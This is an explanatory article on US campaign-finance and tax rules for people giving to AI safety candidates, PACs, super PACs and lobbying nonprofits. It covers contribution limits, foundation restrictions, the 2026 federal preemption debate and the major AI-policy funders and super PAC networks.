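# Individual Donations to AI Safety Candidates, PACs and Lobbying Groups in the United States

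## What political giving for AI safety is, and the vehicles it uses

Political giving for AI safety is money that people give to candidates, political committees and lobbying groups because they want stricter rules for companies that build advanced AI. The donors worry, for instance, that these systems could help someone make a biological weapon or that their operators could lose control of them. In the United States, individuals do much of this giving because federal law bars charitable foundations from election spending and leaves them little room to lobby. These individual gifts are not tax-deductible.

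The simplest choice for a software engineer who cares about AI risk and has $5,000 to give is a candidate's campaign. Contributions made directly to a campaign are called hard money. The law caps them, and the campaign decides how to spend them. For 2025–26, the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which administers federal campaign-finance law, raised the cap to $3,500 per election. The primary and the general election count separately, so one person may give one candidate $7,000 over the cycle, as Inside Political Law's *FEC Raises Contribution Limits for 2025-2026* (2025) explains. The engineer can therefore give one candidate the full $5,000 if she gives before the primary. Afterwards she can normally give the nominee only $3,500 and has to find another candidate for the rest. Many donors give through a conduit, a platform such as ActBlue or WinRed that passes on contributions earmarked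 for a named recipient. Candidates for state office are subject to state limits, which matter because state legislators wrote the AI safety laws that exist so far.

She could instead give to a PAC (political action committee), a registered committee that collects contributions and may pass money on to candidates. According to the FEC's *Contribution limits*, an individual may give a PAC up to $5,000 a year, which is exactly what she has. The PAC can then give a candidate up to $3,500 per election, or $5,000 once it has enough donors and recipients. The PAC chooses the candidates, so she relies on the judgement of people who follow the races more closely than she does.

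A super PAC, by contrast, may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, and may accept money from corporations and unions as well as individuals. The FEC's *Limits on contributions made by nonconnected PACs* states that super PACs cannot contribute to candidates. They make independent expenditures, which expressly support or oppose a candidate without consulting any campaign, typically through television advertisements and mailings. If a super PAC plans an advertisement with the candidate's staff, the law calls this coordination and counts the cost as a contribution, which a super PAC may not make. A hybrid PAC keeps two accounts, one for capped contributions to candidates and one for independent spending. A gift of $5,000 would make the engineer a sizeable donor to most House campaigns, but a very small one to a super PAC with multimillion-dollar donors.

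The remaining two vehicles take their names from the tax code. A 501(c)(4) is a nonprofit that may lobby without limit and do some electoral work. Lobbying here means communicating with legislators or the public to influence specific legislation. A researcher who explains to a Senate aide how companies test their models is not lobbying, but she is if she asks the senator to vote for a particular bill. Electoral work must not become the group's primary activity, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)* (2025). The exact limit is not settled. The legal scholar Aprill (2019) notes in *Examining the Landscape of 501(c)(4) Social Welfare Organizations* that some read the rule as allowing electoral work to make up as much as 49 per cent of a group's activities.

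Gifts to a 501(c)(4) are generally not deductible as charitable contributions (IRS, *Donations to Section 501(c)(4) organizations*). Gifts to a 501(c)(3), which is a charity, are deductible, but a 501(c)(3) may lobby only a little and may not take part in elections. A private foundation, which is a 501(c)(3) funded by one or a few donors, faces stricter lobbying rules than other charities.

If the engineer itemises her deductions and pays a marginal tax rate of 32 per cent, deducting a $5,000 gift to a charity can save her up to $1,600, so the gift costs her as little as $3,400. The same gift to a campaign or a lobbying group costs her the full $5,000. A political gift therefore has to do about one and a half times as much good per dollar received as the charitable one before she should prefer it.

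| Vehicle | Limit per individual, 2025–26 | Deductible? | Donor named publicly? | What the money may buy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate's federal campaign | $3,500 per election | No | Yes, above $200 in a cycle | Whatever the campaign needs: staff, advertising, polling, travel |
| PAC | $5,000 a year | No | Yes, above $200 a year | Capped contributions to candidates; independent expenditures |
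| Super PAC | None | No | Yes, above $200 a year | Independent expenditures, but no contributions to candidates |
| 501(c)(4) nonprofit | None | No | Usually not | Unlimited lobbying; electoral work, if it is not the primary activity |
| 501(c)(3) charity | None | Yes | Usually not | Research and public education; a little lobbying; no electoral work |

A donor may care about publicity as much as tax. Campaigns and committees must report each larger gift as an itemised contribution, with the donor's name, address, occupation and employer, in public filings that anyone can search. Transformer, a publication on AI politics, maintains the *AI Policy FEC Tracker*, which pulls new filings every six hours and groups donors by employer, so a gift from someone at OpenAI or Google DeepMind appears under the company's name. Donors to a 501(c)(4) usually avoid this disclosure. The Joint Committee on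 Taxation's *Present Law and Background Relating to the Federal Tax Treatment* suggests that this relative anonymity may be one reason such groups have become more involved in campaigns in recent decades. When a 501(c)(4) spends on an election, or gives to a super PAC that does, the filings may show only the nonprofit's name. Election spending is called dark money when the public cannot see who the original donors are.

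To decide where her $5,000 would accomplish the most, the engineer also has to estimate the effect of a marginal contribution, meaning the next dollar given. That effect depends on how much money a campaign or group already has and on what its success would mean for policy.

### The policy dispute

Only three states have so far enacted laws that bind the developers of frontier AI, the most capable current models. California adopted SB 53 on 29 September 2025. New York enacted the RAISE Act on 19 December, and an amendment signed in March 2026 aligned it with California's law, according to the IAPP's *The new frontier*. Illinois followed on 6 July 2026. All three states impose transparency, safety and reporting duties on large developers. Illinois also requires a yearly audit by an independent third party, under an act that takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety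 Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026).

These narrow statutes deal with the most severe harms, such as help with weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks. Only a state's attorney general can enforce them, so a person harmed by a model cannot sue under them. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that OpenAI has endorsed the shared framework as the basis of a de facto national standard. The harder dispute is over who may write the next rules and whether they may be stricter.

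The industry's main request is federal preemption, a federal law that overrides state AI laws. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) reports the industry's argument that fifty different regimes would slow development and give China an advantage. Lawyers who advise companies, such as Levi and colleagues, do describe a patchwork of state laws. But MultiState finds that the three frontier laws have nearly identical definitions, requirements and enforcement. On catastrophic risk, the patchwork is therefore mostly a prediction, though a reasonable one if more states add their own duties, as Illinois did.

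Safety groups do not oppose a national law in principle. In a 16 September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and more than a dozen other organisations asked for one with mandatory government standards and compulsory independent evaluation of advanced models. They wanted it to set a minimum that states remain free to exceed. They fear a deal in which Congress overrides the state laws and replaces them with something weaker.

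Congress has gone back and forth on that trade. The Senate stripped a preemption provision from a budget bill in July 2025, but by November Republican lawmakers were circulating new language (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). On 2 June 2026 OpenAI published a blueprint for what it calls "reverse federalism", which the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) summarises as writing the California, New York and Illinois provisions into federal law and then preempting the states.

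Two days later Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act, which offered a version of the bargain. Large developers would publish their plans for handling catastrophic risk and submit to audits twice a year by federally licensed organisations. In return, for three years states could not regulate the "development" of AI models, which the draft defined as everything a developer does before deployment. State laws on the use of finished products, such as companion chatbots, would survive, but DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) suggests that the three frontier laws might not. The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours, and Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's complaint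 that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

The sponsors then narrowed preemption to the catastrophic risks that the federal framework covers before introducing the bill in July as the FRONTIER Act, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. That left child safety, privacy and consumer protection to the states, but preemption still covered the subject of the frontier laws. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were working in September on a draft that would have given the federal government tougher powers, including one to block unsafe models, and would also have overridden state AI laws. That month Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, counted eleven AI bills that had cleared committee, none of which had reached the House floor.

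By early December 2026 the leading proposals had changed character. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare three of them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones, and none would preempt stronger state laws. They differ in how much they demand:

- Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and contains no binding federal safety standards.
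- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would set up licensing, so that a developer needs approval before it releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two House Democrats and one Republican, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. It would also let the regulator require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

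Hashim and colleagues clearly welcome the bills, but they see the SAFE AI Act's timetable as its main weakness because most of its measures would start only after 18 months. Congress's calendar is a more immediate obstacle. None of the three bills has become law, and any that has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse. Its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it and find votes among the members elected in November.

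### Why both sides spent on the 2026 midterms

That sequence of events largely explains the timing of the money. At the time of the 2024 election, no state had enacted a frontier AI law. Two years later three states had, though Illinois's act had not yet taken effect, and the industry had failed to get Congress to override those laws. Companies and investors who wanted preemption needed a friendlier Congress, and they also had reason to deter other legislators from pushing tougher rules. Stan describes the industry's super PACs as pursuing both aims, seeking a single national framework and the defeat of lawmakers who push such rules. People who wanted to keep the state laws or pass a strict federal one also had reason to care who sat in Congress, and some of them now had AI fortunes to spend. In *The AI factions*, Gage (2026) calls the November vote the first general-election test for AI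 political money.

The best-funded network on the industry side is Leading the Future, whose donors include the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its chief opponent, the Public First network, gets much of its money from Anthropic, one of the largest AI developers, and from people who work there. Because industry money funds both sides, groups are better distinguished by the policies they support than by who funds them. An industry-aligned group favours lighter or purely federal AI rules and gets most of its funds from AI executives and investors. A safety-aligned group favours candidates or laws that would bind AI developers more strictly, wherever its money comes from.

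Safety-aligned groups have different goals. Public First's backers believe advanced AI could be catastrophic and that both parties need to address it, so the group supports Democrats and Republicans. Gage distinguishes them from a more populist camp, which includes the super PACs Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together. That camp is concerned with who controls AI rather than with the technology itself. It wants to make the industry's money a political liability and the Democrats the party that stands up to the industry. An engineer worried about losing control of AI systems could give $5,000 to either camp, and a spending tracker could list the donation as "pro-safety" either way.

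## Why foundations cannot pay for elections and may pay only a little for lobbying

Charities and private foundations hold much of the money behind AI safety research, and federal tax law bars them from spending any of it on elections. But public charities may lobby up to a spending limit, and private foundations may support charities that lobby. A funder who gives up the tax deduction can do much more in both areas.

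### The ban on electioneering

Congress forbids every 501(c)(3), including foundations and research institutes, to take part in a campaign for public office. The IRS's *Restriction of political campaign intervention by Section 501(c)(3) tax-exempt organizations* lists contributions to campaign funds and public statements for or against a candidate as clear violations. The ban also covers indirect participation, so a charity cannot give to a super PAC or pay a 501(c)(4) to run advertisements for a candidate. A charity that violates the ban can lose its tax exemption and owe excise taxes. If the violation is flagrant, the IRS can assess the tax immediately and ask a court to stop further spending, according to the Congressional Research Service's *501(c)(3)s and Campaign Activity*.

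Charities may still do nonpartisan work around elections, such as voter guides, candidate forums and registration drives. An AI safety charity could ask every candidate in a House race the same questions about testing advanced models and publish all the answers in full. It would break the law if it edited the answers to favour one candidate.

The ban on electioneering by charities dates from 1954, when Lyndon Johnson, then a senator, added it to a tax bill on the Senate floor. Johnson likened it to a 1934 rule that he said denied tax exemption to groups that lobbied. The Congressional Research Service points out that he misdescribed the 1934 rule, which denied exemption only if lobbying was a substantial part of a group's activities. That is why a charity today may lobby a little but may not electioneer at all.

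### How much a charity may lobby

The 1934 rule puts no number on "substantial", which makes cautious charities nervous. Section 501(h) of the Internal Revenue Code offers most of them an alternative. A charity files a one-page form, and the IRS then judges its lobbying against a spending limit. The limit is a percentage of what the charity spends on its mission each year, and the percentage falls as spending rises. For a charity that spends $2 million a year, the bands in the IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity* work out like this:

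| Part of the year's spending | Share allowed for lobbying | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| First $500,000 | 20% | $100,000 |
| $500,000 to $1 million | 15% | $75,000 |
| $1 million to $1.5 million | 10% | $50,000 |
| $1.5 million to $2 million | 5% | $25,000 |
| Whole $2 million | 12.5% | $250,000 |

The charity could spend the full $250,000 on direct lobbying, which means telling legislators or their staff its view on a bill. It could spend only a quarter of that, $62,500, on grassroots lobbying, which means urging the public to press legislators (Political Law Briefing, 2026). If the charity spent $300,000 on lobbying in one year, it would owe a 25 per cent tax on the $50,000 excess, or $12,500. A charity that lobbies too much over a four-year period may lose its tax exemption.

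Large charities can spend only a smaller share of their budgets on lobbying. The limit stops rising at $1 million, which a charity reaches when it spends $17 million a year, so one that spends $50 million can put only 2 per cent of its budget into lobbying. However, much policy work does not count towards the limit. For example, a full and fair analysis of an AI bill does not count, even if it reaches a conclusion about the bill, as long as it does not urge readers to contact their legislators.

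### The penalty taxes on private foundations

Private foundations cannot use the 501(h) test. Section 4945 of the code instead taxes them on any money they spend to influence legislation or the outcome of a specific election. It also taxes them on voter registration drives, unless the drive is nonpartisan, covers at least five states and meets several other conditions.

The tax on such spending is close to a prohibition. Under the rates in PolicyRisk's *Taxes on Taxable Expenditures*, a foundation that gives $100,000 to a super PAC owes $20,000, and a manager who approved the gift knowing it was taxable owes another $5,000. If the foundation does not correct the payment in time, usually by trying to get the money back, it owes a further $100,000. The gift also breaks the ban on electioneering and puts the foundation's tax exemption at risk.

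The IRS's *Treasury Decision 8308* (1990) nevertheless allows foundations to support charities that lobby. A foundation owes no tax on a general-support grant to a public charity if it does not earmark the money for lobbying. It could give $500,000 to the $2 million charity in the example above, and the charity could then decide for itself to spend part of the grant on lobbying, within its $250,000 limit.

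A foundation's grant for a particular project may be as large as the part of the project's budget that is not for lobbying. If a charity budgets $400,000 for a project on AI auditing, including $60,000 for lobbying, a foundation may give up to $340,000. The regulations apply this limit to each foundation separately, so a second foundation could give the remaining $60,000. Together the two grants would cover the whole project, including the lobbying, as long as neither was earmarked for lobbying.

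### Donor-advised funds

A donor-advised fund is an account at a public charity, called the sponsor. The donor takes the tax deduction when she pays money in and can recommend grants from the account years later, but the sponsor legally owns the money and makes the grants. Since the sponsor is a 501(c)(3), it cannot send any money to a candidate, a PAC or a super PAC, whatever the donor recommends. But it can give general support to a charity that lobbies.

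This matters to people at AI companies who move shares into such a fund in a good year and decide later where the money should go. They can no longer use that money for elections. The fund's sponsor may legally grant it to a 501(c)(4) for charitable work if the sponsor supervises the spending, but many sponsors avoid the paperwork and give only to charities.

### Whether a foundation can fund a 501(c)(4)

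*Stop donating to AI safety research*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, overstates the law when it describes most private foundations, donor-advised funds and corporate matching programmes as "structurally barred from significant C4 giving". The post gives this as one reason why individuals should fund lobbying groups.

A private foundation may make a grant to a 501(c)(4) if the money is for charitable work and the foundation exercises "expenditure responsibility" under section 4945. The foundation looks into the group beforehand and has it sign an agreement to spend the grant only on the stated purpose, and not on lobbying or electioneering. The group then reports on how it spent the money, and the foundation reports to the IRS. A foundation could pay Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), the 501(c)(4) behind the September letter to Senate leaders, to study how to test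 advanced models, but it could not pay ARI's lobbyists.

Such a grant can still help the lobbyists indirectly. If ARI would have paid for the study anyway, the grant frees the same amount of its own money for lobbying. This effect cannot exceed what a group already spends on charitable work. A 501(c)(4) that does little except lobby therefore gains almost nothing, and the forum post is roughly right about such groups.

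Foundations and donors can also work through a public charity that operates alongside a 501(c)(4). The best-known example is a network of progressive funds created by the consulting firm Arabella Advisors. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *$1 Billion in Gifts Attracts New Attention to the Rules on Charities* explains that donors could deduct gifts to the network's charity, the New Venture Fund, but not gifts to its advocacy group, the Sixteen Thirty Fund. The charity's eight largest contributions in one tax filing ranged from $26 million to $105 million. The *Chronicle* worried that donors got both secrecy and a deduction for money that could benefit progressive politicians and causes.

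A more direct option for a very rich donor is to set up her own 501(c)(4) beside the family foundation. A law-firm advisory on JD Supra calls this arrangement increasingly popular, and it has a tax advantage that partly makes up for the lost deduction. Suppose a founder holds $10 million of shares that cost her almost nothing. She would owe capital gains tax on nearly the whole amount if she sold them, but she would owe neither that tax nor gift tax if she gave them to her 501(c)(4), which could then sell them.

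The 501(c)(4) then owes tax on its investment income or its election spending for the year, whichever is less. If it spends $2 million on elections in the year it sells the shares, it owes tax on that $2 million, or about $420,000 at the 21 per cent corporate rate. If it waits for a year with no investment income, it owes nothing. The advisory warns that a donor may not give to a 501(c)(4) just so that it will pass the money on to a campaign or a super PAC. The law treats that as a contribution in someone else's name, and prosecutors pursue it.

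Finally, a funder can give as a private person. She loses only the charitable deduction, which has been worth less since the start of 2026. Donors can no longer deduct the first 0.5 per cent of their income that they give to charity, and the federal tax saving for top earners is capped at 35 per cent. *Stop donating to AI safety research* calculates that someone who earns $5 million and gives $1 million to charity saves $341,250 in tax, so the gift costs $658,750. Someone who earns $3 million and gives $15,000 saves nothing, because the gift does not exceed the threshold, so a political gift of the same size would cost that donor no more than a charitable one.

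The new threshold also affects the engineer with $5,000 to give. If she earns $250,000 and makes no other charitable gifts, she can deduct only $3,750. At a tax rate of 32 per cent, she saves $1,200 instead of the $1,600 she would have saved with a full deduction.

### What the large AI safety funders do

Coefficient Giving, the largest funder in the field, already has every type of legal entity it would need. It was called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, and most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. According to its *Our Structure*, it makes grants through entities including a public charity, donor-advised funds, the Good Ventures Foundation and a 501(c)(4), the Coefficient Giving Action Fund.

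The Action Fund spent $58.6 million in 2024, according to the tax filings in ProPublica's *Open Philanthropy Action Fund*. Its 2022 filing, reproduced in Intellispect's *Open Philanthropy Action Fund*, records all $48.8 million of that year's contributions as noncash, which would fit gifts of shares. In the same filing, the fund told the IRS that grantees might use its money for direct or grassroots lobbying. But its grants that year also went to AI safety research events, so the fund's size is a poor guide to how much lobbying it pays for.

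Some of the money has gone to AI lobbying groups. Open Philanthropy's *Americans for Responsible Innovation* records a recommended grant of $3 million over two years to ARI for general support. Tax data collected by Impala show that the Action Fund gave ARI about $2.9 million in 2024. ARI's sister charity, the Center for Responsible Innovation, which does policy research and education, received a separate $3 million, also for general support. Splitting the support lets a funder use deductible money for research and save non-deductible money for lobbying. The Action Fund also hires lobbyists. Legis1 found two reports for the second quarter of 2026, each disclosing $110,000 paid to the firm Kyle House Group, though neither listed an issue.

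The Action Fund has also paid for electoral work outside AI. In October 2019 it gave $750,000 to Real Justice PAC, the only federal contribution listed in SomaliScan's *Open Philanthropy Action Fund*, which compiles campaign-finance records. Open Philanthropy said the PAC would use the money to elect reform-minded prosecutors and sheriffs. SomaliScan also lists 2018 gifts of $3 million and $1 million to the campaign for Proposition 12, a California ballot measure on farm animals. It lists each of these gifts three times, which looks like duplication. Tax law treats ballot measure campaigns as lobbying because voters are in effect the legislature, so the Real Justice PAC gift is the better precedent for spending on AI safety candidates.

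Tuna and Moskovitz have also given as individuals. In May 2018 Open Philanthropy's staff recommended that Tuna personally contribute $350,000 to the Real Justice PAC (*Real Justice PAC*, 2018). That year Moskovitz gave $3 million to MoveOn.org Political Action and $2 million to the Senate Majority PAC, both of which support Democrats, according to *Open Philanthropy Action Fund* on the conservative watchdog site InfluenceWatch.

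The couple have so far avoided the AI super PACs. When news reports in late 2025 linked Moskovitz to Public First, a representative said that neither he nor his philanthropic organisations were funding it. Gizmodo's *The Latest Thing AI Is Accelerating Is How Much U.S. Elections Suck* reports this denial but no reason for it. Coefficient Giving's account of its structure neither rules out electoral grants nor explains when the Action Fund would make them. The usual explanation, that Coefficient Giving fears for its reputation, comes from outsiders, including a commenter on *Update on the Alex Bores campaign*, a 2026 forum post, who called this understanding "possibly mistaken".

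Much less is clear about two smaller funders, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which advises wealthy donors on grants, and Manifund, a charity through which donors fund projects online. The same commenter wrote that neither has a 501(c)(4), but was repeating an answer from the chatbot Claude, so this deserves little weight. As a 501(c)(3), Manifund cannot intervene in elections, and it can lobby or pay for lobbying only within a charity's limits. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's main donor has been Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian co-founder of Skype, and American law bars foreign nationals from election giving unless they have permanent residence. That ban does not cover donations to lobbying groups, and a commenter on *AI policy 501(c)(4) recommendations for individual donors* passes on a report that Encode, an AI advocacy group, received a grant from the fund. Neither funder appears to have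 explained publicly why it stays out of politics, or whether it would set up an organization to enter.

### How much of the gap is law and how much is choice

The law alone explains why foundations give no hard money. Corporations, including incorporated nonprofits, may not contribute to federal candidates, so even a 501(c)(4) with tens of millions of dollars cannot give a House campaign $3,500. Even people who follow the subject closely can miss this rule. When Alex Bores, the New York legislator who championed the RAISE Act, was running for Congress, a commenter on *Update on the Alex Bores campaign* proposed that Coefficient Giving's 501(c)(4) give him $1 million. Another reader pointed out that this would be illegal, though the fund could give to a super PAC.

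The law bars super PAC donations only from money that donors have already put into foundations and other charities. Moskovitz and Tuna could give from the rest of their fortune or through the Action Fund, and other philanthropists do give large sums in these ways. The 501(c)(4) in George Soros's network gave $15.2 million to Future Forward USA Action in 2023, according to Kindora's *Open Society Action Fund Inc*. Kindora lists the purpose as policy advocacy, but the recipient is the sister nonprofit of the main super PAC that backed the Democratic presidential ticket in 2024. Coefficient Giving has chosen not to spend similar sums on AI races.

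The amount spent on lobbying is also mostly a matter of choice, because safety groups have spent so little that the legal limits hardly restrict them. *Stop donating to AI safety research* reports $310,000 in 2025 lobbying by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which it treats as the largest safety-aligned 501(c)(4). Under the 501(h) bands, an ordinary charity with a $3.2 million budget could spend that much on lobbying while receiving general support from foundations. The comparison is rough because federal lobbying reports and the tax code define lobbying differently, but a few mid-sized charities could clearly have multiplied the total without any 501(c)(4) money.

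A commenter on the same post argues that if tax law were the main obstacle, charities that campaign publicly about AI risk should have plenty of money, because foundations may fund them freely. The commenter names several, including Palisade and PauseAI US, and reports that nearly all of them are short of funds. This evidence is imperfect, because some of these groups want to halt AI development and funders may disagree with them. But Coefficient Giving's predecessor also ended its support for AI safety work at the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, though no tax rule required it to. Open Philanthropy's *Foundation for American Innovation* records the final grant of $423,500.

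The forum post overstates how far funders avoid policy. It counts only three policy grants among 158 AI grants that Coefficient Giving made in 2025. Another commenter named five more recipients of over $1 million, including the Center for a New American Security and GovAI, a research centre on AI governance. The author accepted that searching for the word "policy" was crude. All five appear to be charities, however, so the correction shows that Coefficient Giving is willing to fund policy research, but not that it pays for much lobbying.

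A foundation that expects hostile scrutiny also has good reason to stay well inside the legal limits, even when its lawyers think a grant is permissible. *Inside Job* (Mintz, 2026), a paper on the MacArthur Foundation's website, describes how the Trump administration and its allies went after foundations and nonprofits in 2025, in fields from climate change to voting rights, more fiercely than many had expected.

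For an individual donor, the distinction affects how long the gap is likely to last. The Action Fund's directors could decide at any time to put a tenth of its annual spending into super PACs, which at 2024 levels would equal more than 1,100 gifts of $5,000. A donor who gives to a super PAC or a lobbying group because foundations are absent is therefore relying partly on a few people not changing their minds. Contributions to a candidate's campaign carry much less of this risk because institutional funders cannot make them.

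## How much an individual may give, and who may not give at all

Federal law caps what one person may give to a candidate, a party or an ordinary PAC. It sets no cap on gifts to a super PAC or on a person's total giving to all recipients. Within these rules, an engineer at an AI company who is an American citizen can spend as much as she likes on elections, while a colleague on a work visa may not give to a candidate at all.

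### The limits for 2025–26

The $3,500 limit on gifts to a candidate applies to each election, while the limits on gifts to PACs and parties apply to each calendar year. The law firm Perkins Coie gives the example of a donor who gave a national party committee the maximum of $44,300 in 2025 and could give it another $44,300 in 2026. A donor who puts off a PAC gift until January can no longer use the previous year's $5,000 limit.

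Parties may accept much more than candidates. Under the FEC's *Contribution limits for 2025–2026* (2025), a person may give $10,000 a year to a party's state and local committees combined and $44,300 a year to each of its three national committees, one of which works on House races and another on Senate races. The national committees also keep separate accounts for buildings, legal disputes and the presidential convention, and a person may give a further $132,900 a year to each account. A donor who gave the maximum to every national committee and account of one party would give $1,063,200 a year.

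The FEC adjusts the candidate and national party limits for inflation in odd-numbered years, but the $5,000 limit on gifts to a PAC stays fixed. Inside Political Law lists the $3,500 candidate limit for the cycle that ended on 3 November 2026, so a new limit will apply to gifts for the 2028 elections.

Until 2014 the law also capped the total one person could give to all federal candidates, at $48,600 for the 2013–14 cycle. The Supreme Court struck down that cap in *McCutcheon v. FEC*, so a donor may now give the maximum to any number of candidates.

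States set their own rules for contributions to state races, and these vary widely. In 2025–26 a person could give a candidate for California's legislature $5,900 per election, while Texas sets no limit for legislative candidates. The rules depend on the office a candidate seeks, so Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, raised money under the federal limits when he ran for Congress.

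### Why super PACs have no limit

Since *Buckley v. Valeo* in 1976, the Supreme Court has allowed Congress to limit contributions but not what a person spends independently. The Court reasoned that a large gift to a politician might buy a favour in return, while a candidate who has no say in independent spending has less reason to reward it.

Two decisions in 2010 extended that reasoning. In *Citizens United v. FEC*, the Supreme Court held that corporations may also spend without limit on elections, as long as they act independently of the candidates. Two months later, in *SpeechNow.org v. FEC*, a federal appeals court in Washington struck down the $5,000 limit on donations to groups that only make independent expenditures. The judges reasoned that if independent spending cannot corrupt a candidate, neither can a donation that funds it. These groups soon became known as super PACs.

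The courts let a super PAC take unlimited money only because it is supposed to be independent of candidates, which is why the law is so strict about coordination. Many people still suspect that a politician feels grateful for a $2 million advertising campaign she did not ask for.

### What changed for parties in 2026

Until 30 June 2026, the law capped what a party could spend in coordination with its own candidates. According to the Supreme Court, the 2026 cap for a national party was between $65,300 and $130,600 for a House candidate, and up to $4,071,800 for a Senate candidate in the largest state. The Court struck down these caps by six votes to three in *NRSC v. FEC*, so a party can now plan an advertisement with its candidate and pay for all of it.

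According to the FEC's *Supreme Court finds limits on coordinated party expenditures unconstitutional* (2026), the Court now accepts limits on campaign money only to prevent the exchange of contributions for official acts, or the appearance of it. The Court thought that the limits on contributions to candidates and the rules on disclosure and earmarking already did enough to prevent that. Campaigns & Elections' *Supreme Court Strikes Down Campaign Finance Limits* ranks the decision among the most consequential since *Citizens United*.

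*Supreme Court Decision in National Republican Senatorial Committee v. Federal Election Commission* (Covington, 2026) notes that the decision did not raise the limits on individual donations. But *NRSC v. FEC* (Hong, Ricciardelli and colleagues, 2026) points out that parties may now be more appealing to donors. That is probably less true for someone who gives because of AI. If she earmarks her $44,300 for one candidate, the law counts it as a gift to that candidate, and it breaks the $3,500 limit. If she does not earmark it, the party will spend it on its closest races, whatever its nominees think about AI.

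### Who may not give

**Foreign nationals.** The JD Supra advisory explains that only citizens and lawful permanent residents may give to candidates and parties, including in state and local races. The same restriction applies to giving to PACs and super PACs. It excludes many AI researchers, because the field recruits heavily from abroad and a green card can take years. Two foreign professionals working temporarily in New York challenged the restriction in *Bluman v. FEC* but lost in 2011, and the Supreme Court affirmed the ruling in 2012.

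Foreign nationals also cannot take part in decisions about election spending. For example, a British policy director at an American safety group cannot help choose which candidates the group's super PAC supports. She can still volunteer for a campaign without pay, or donate to a 501(c)(4) for its lobbying.

**Federal contractors.** A person or company with a federal contract may not contribute to federal candidates, parties or political committees from the start of negotiations until the work is complete. The ban covers an independent researcher who advises a federal agency under a contract in her own name, but it does not apply to a contractor's employees who give their own money.

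It is unclear whether this ban covers a gift connected to the AI search company Perplexity. In November 2025 the GSA (2025), the federal government's purchasing agency, announced a deal to supply Perplexity's product for 25 cents per agency. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* describes the company as a contractor barred from spending on elections. It reports that Perplexity gave $100,000 to Leading the Future, the main industry-aligned super PAC, through "a technically separate entity" called Perplex AI. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* lists the gift as a corporate donation from Perplexity.

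The gift may still be legal. In earlier cases the FEC has let a contractor's parent company contribute when it was a separate legal entity with enough income of its own to cover the gift. For Perplex AI, legality would depend on which company signed the federal contract, whether contract talks had begun before the gift, and where the $100,000 came from. Campaign filings do not establish these facts, so it is fair to question the gift but not to conclude that it broke the law.

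**Straw donors.** Nobody may give in another person's name or repay someone else for a contribution. For example, a founder who has already given a candidate $7,000 cannot give ten employees $3,500 each to pass on. According to the JD Supra advisory, prosecutors have charged executives who hid repayments to straw donors in expense claims or bonuses. In 2022, prosecutors brought a straw-donor charge against Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX.

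**People in finance.** Under a 2010 Securities and Exchange Commission rule, an investment adviser can lose two years of fees from a state or city pension fund if one of its "covered associates" gives too much to an official with influence over who manages the fund's money. Covered associates are mainly a firm's executives and the employees who seek government clients. The rule as adopted let them give up to $350 per election to an official they could vote for and $150 to any other official.

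The rule covers federal candidates only if they hold, or are also seeking, a relevant state or local office, as when a governor runs for the Senate. Whether it covers a state legislator depends on her powers over the fund. Many firms avoid the problem by requiring staff to ask permission before making any political donation, so a hedge fund employee should check with her compliance department before giving to the author of a state AI law.

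Many states and cities have similar "pay-to-play" laws for other businesses that seek government contracts. A company can lose an existing contract because of one mistaken contribution.

### Employee PACs and AnthroPAC

A corporation may not give its own money to a federal candidate, but it may run a PAC, pay the PAC's running costs, and ask its staff for voluntary contributions, which the PAC then gives to candidates. Each employee may give the PAC up to $5,000 a year, the same limit as for any other PAC. Even a federal contractor may have a PAC, because the contributions come from individuals.

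Anthropic announced its own, AnthroPAC, in April 2026. By late May it had raised $119,019 but had not chosen any candidates, according to Transformer's *AI safety's 'hard money' may be its secret weapon in the midterms*, which said it would probably support both parties. That money was enough to give 34 candidates $3,500 each for one election. OpenAI has no such PAC.

A gift to AnthroPAC normally doesn't count toward an employee's limits on giving to candidates. If she has already given Bores $7,000, she may still give the PAC $5,000, and the PAC may also support Bores. But she may not earmark her money for him or give it knowing that a substantial part will go to him.

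### Coordination and the concern about DREAM NYC

As the Supreme Court noted in *NRSC*, the FEC counts spending as coordinated if the spender cooperates or consults with a campaign about it, or acts because the campaign asked for it or suggested it. For advertisements and mailings, the agency's regulations set a more exact test. A communication is coordinated only if it meets all three parts:

- **Payment:** someone other than the campaign paid for it.
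- **Content:** it urges people to vote for or against a candidate, reuses the campaign's own material, or names a House or Senate candidate to local voters in the 90 days before an election.
- **Conduct:** the campaign asked for it, helped to decide what it said or who saw it, or had substantial discussions with the group about the campaign's plans. It can also be enough that a consultant or former staff member who worked for the campaign in the previous 120 days used its private plans to produce the communication.

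Using information that a campaign has made public generally does not count as coordination. Campaigns therefore often describe their preferred messages and target voters on their websites, where a friendly super PAC can read them.

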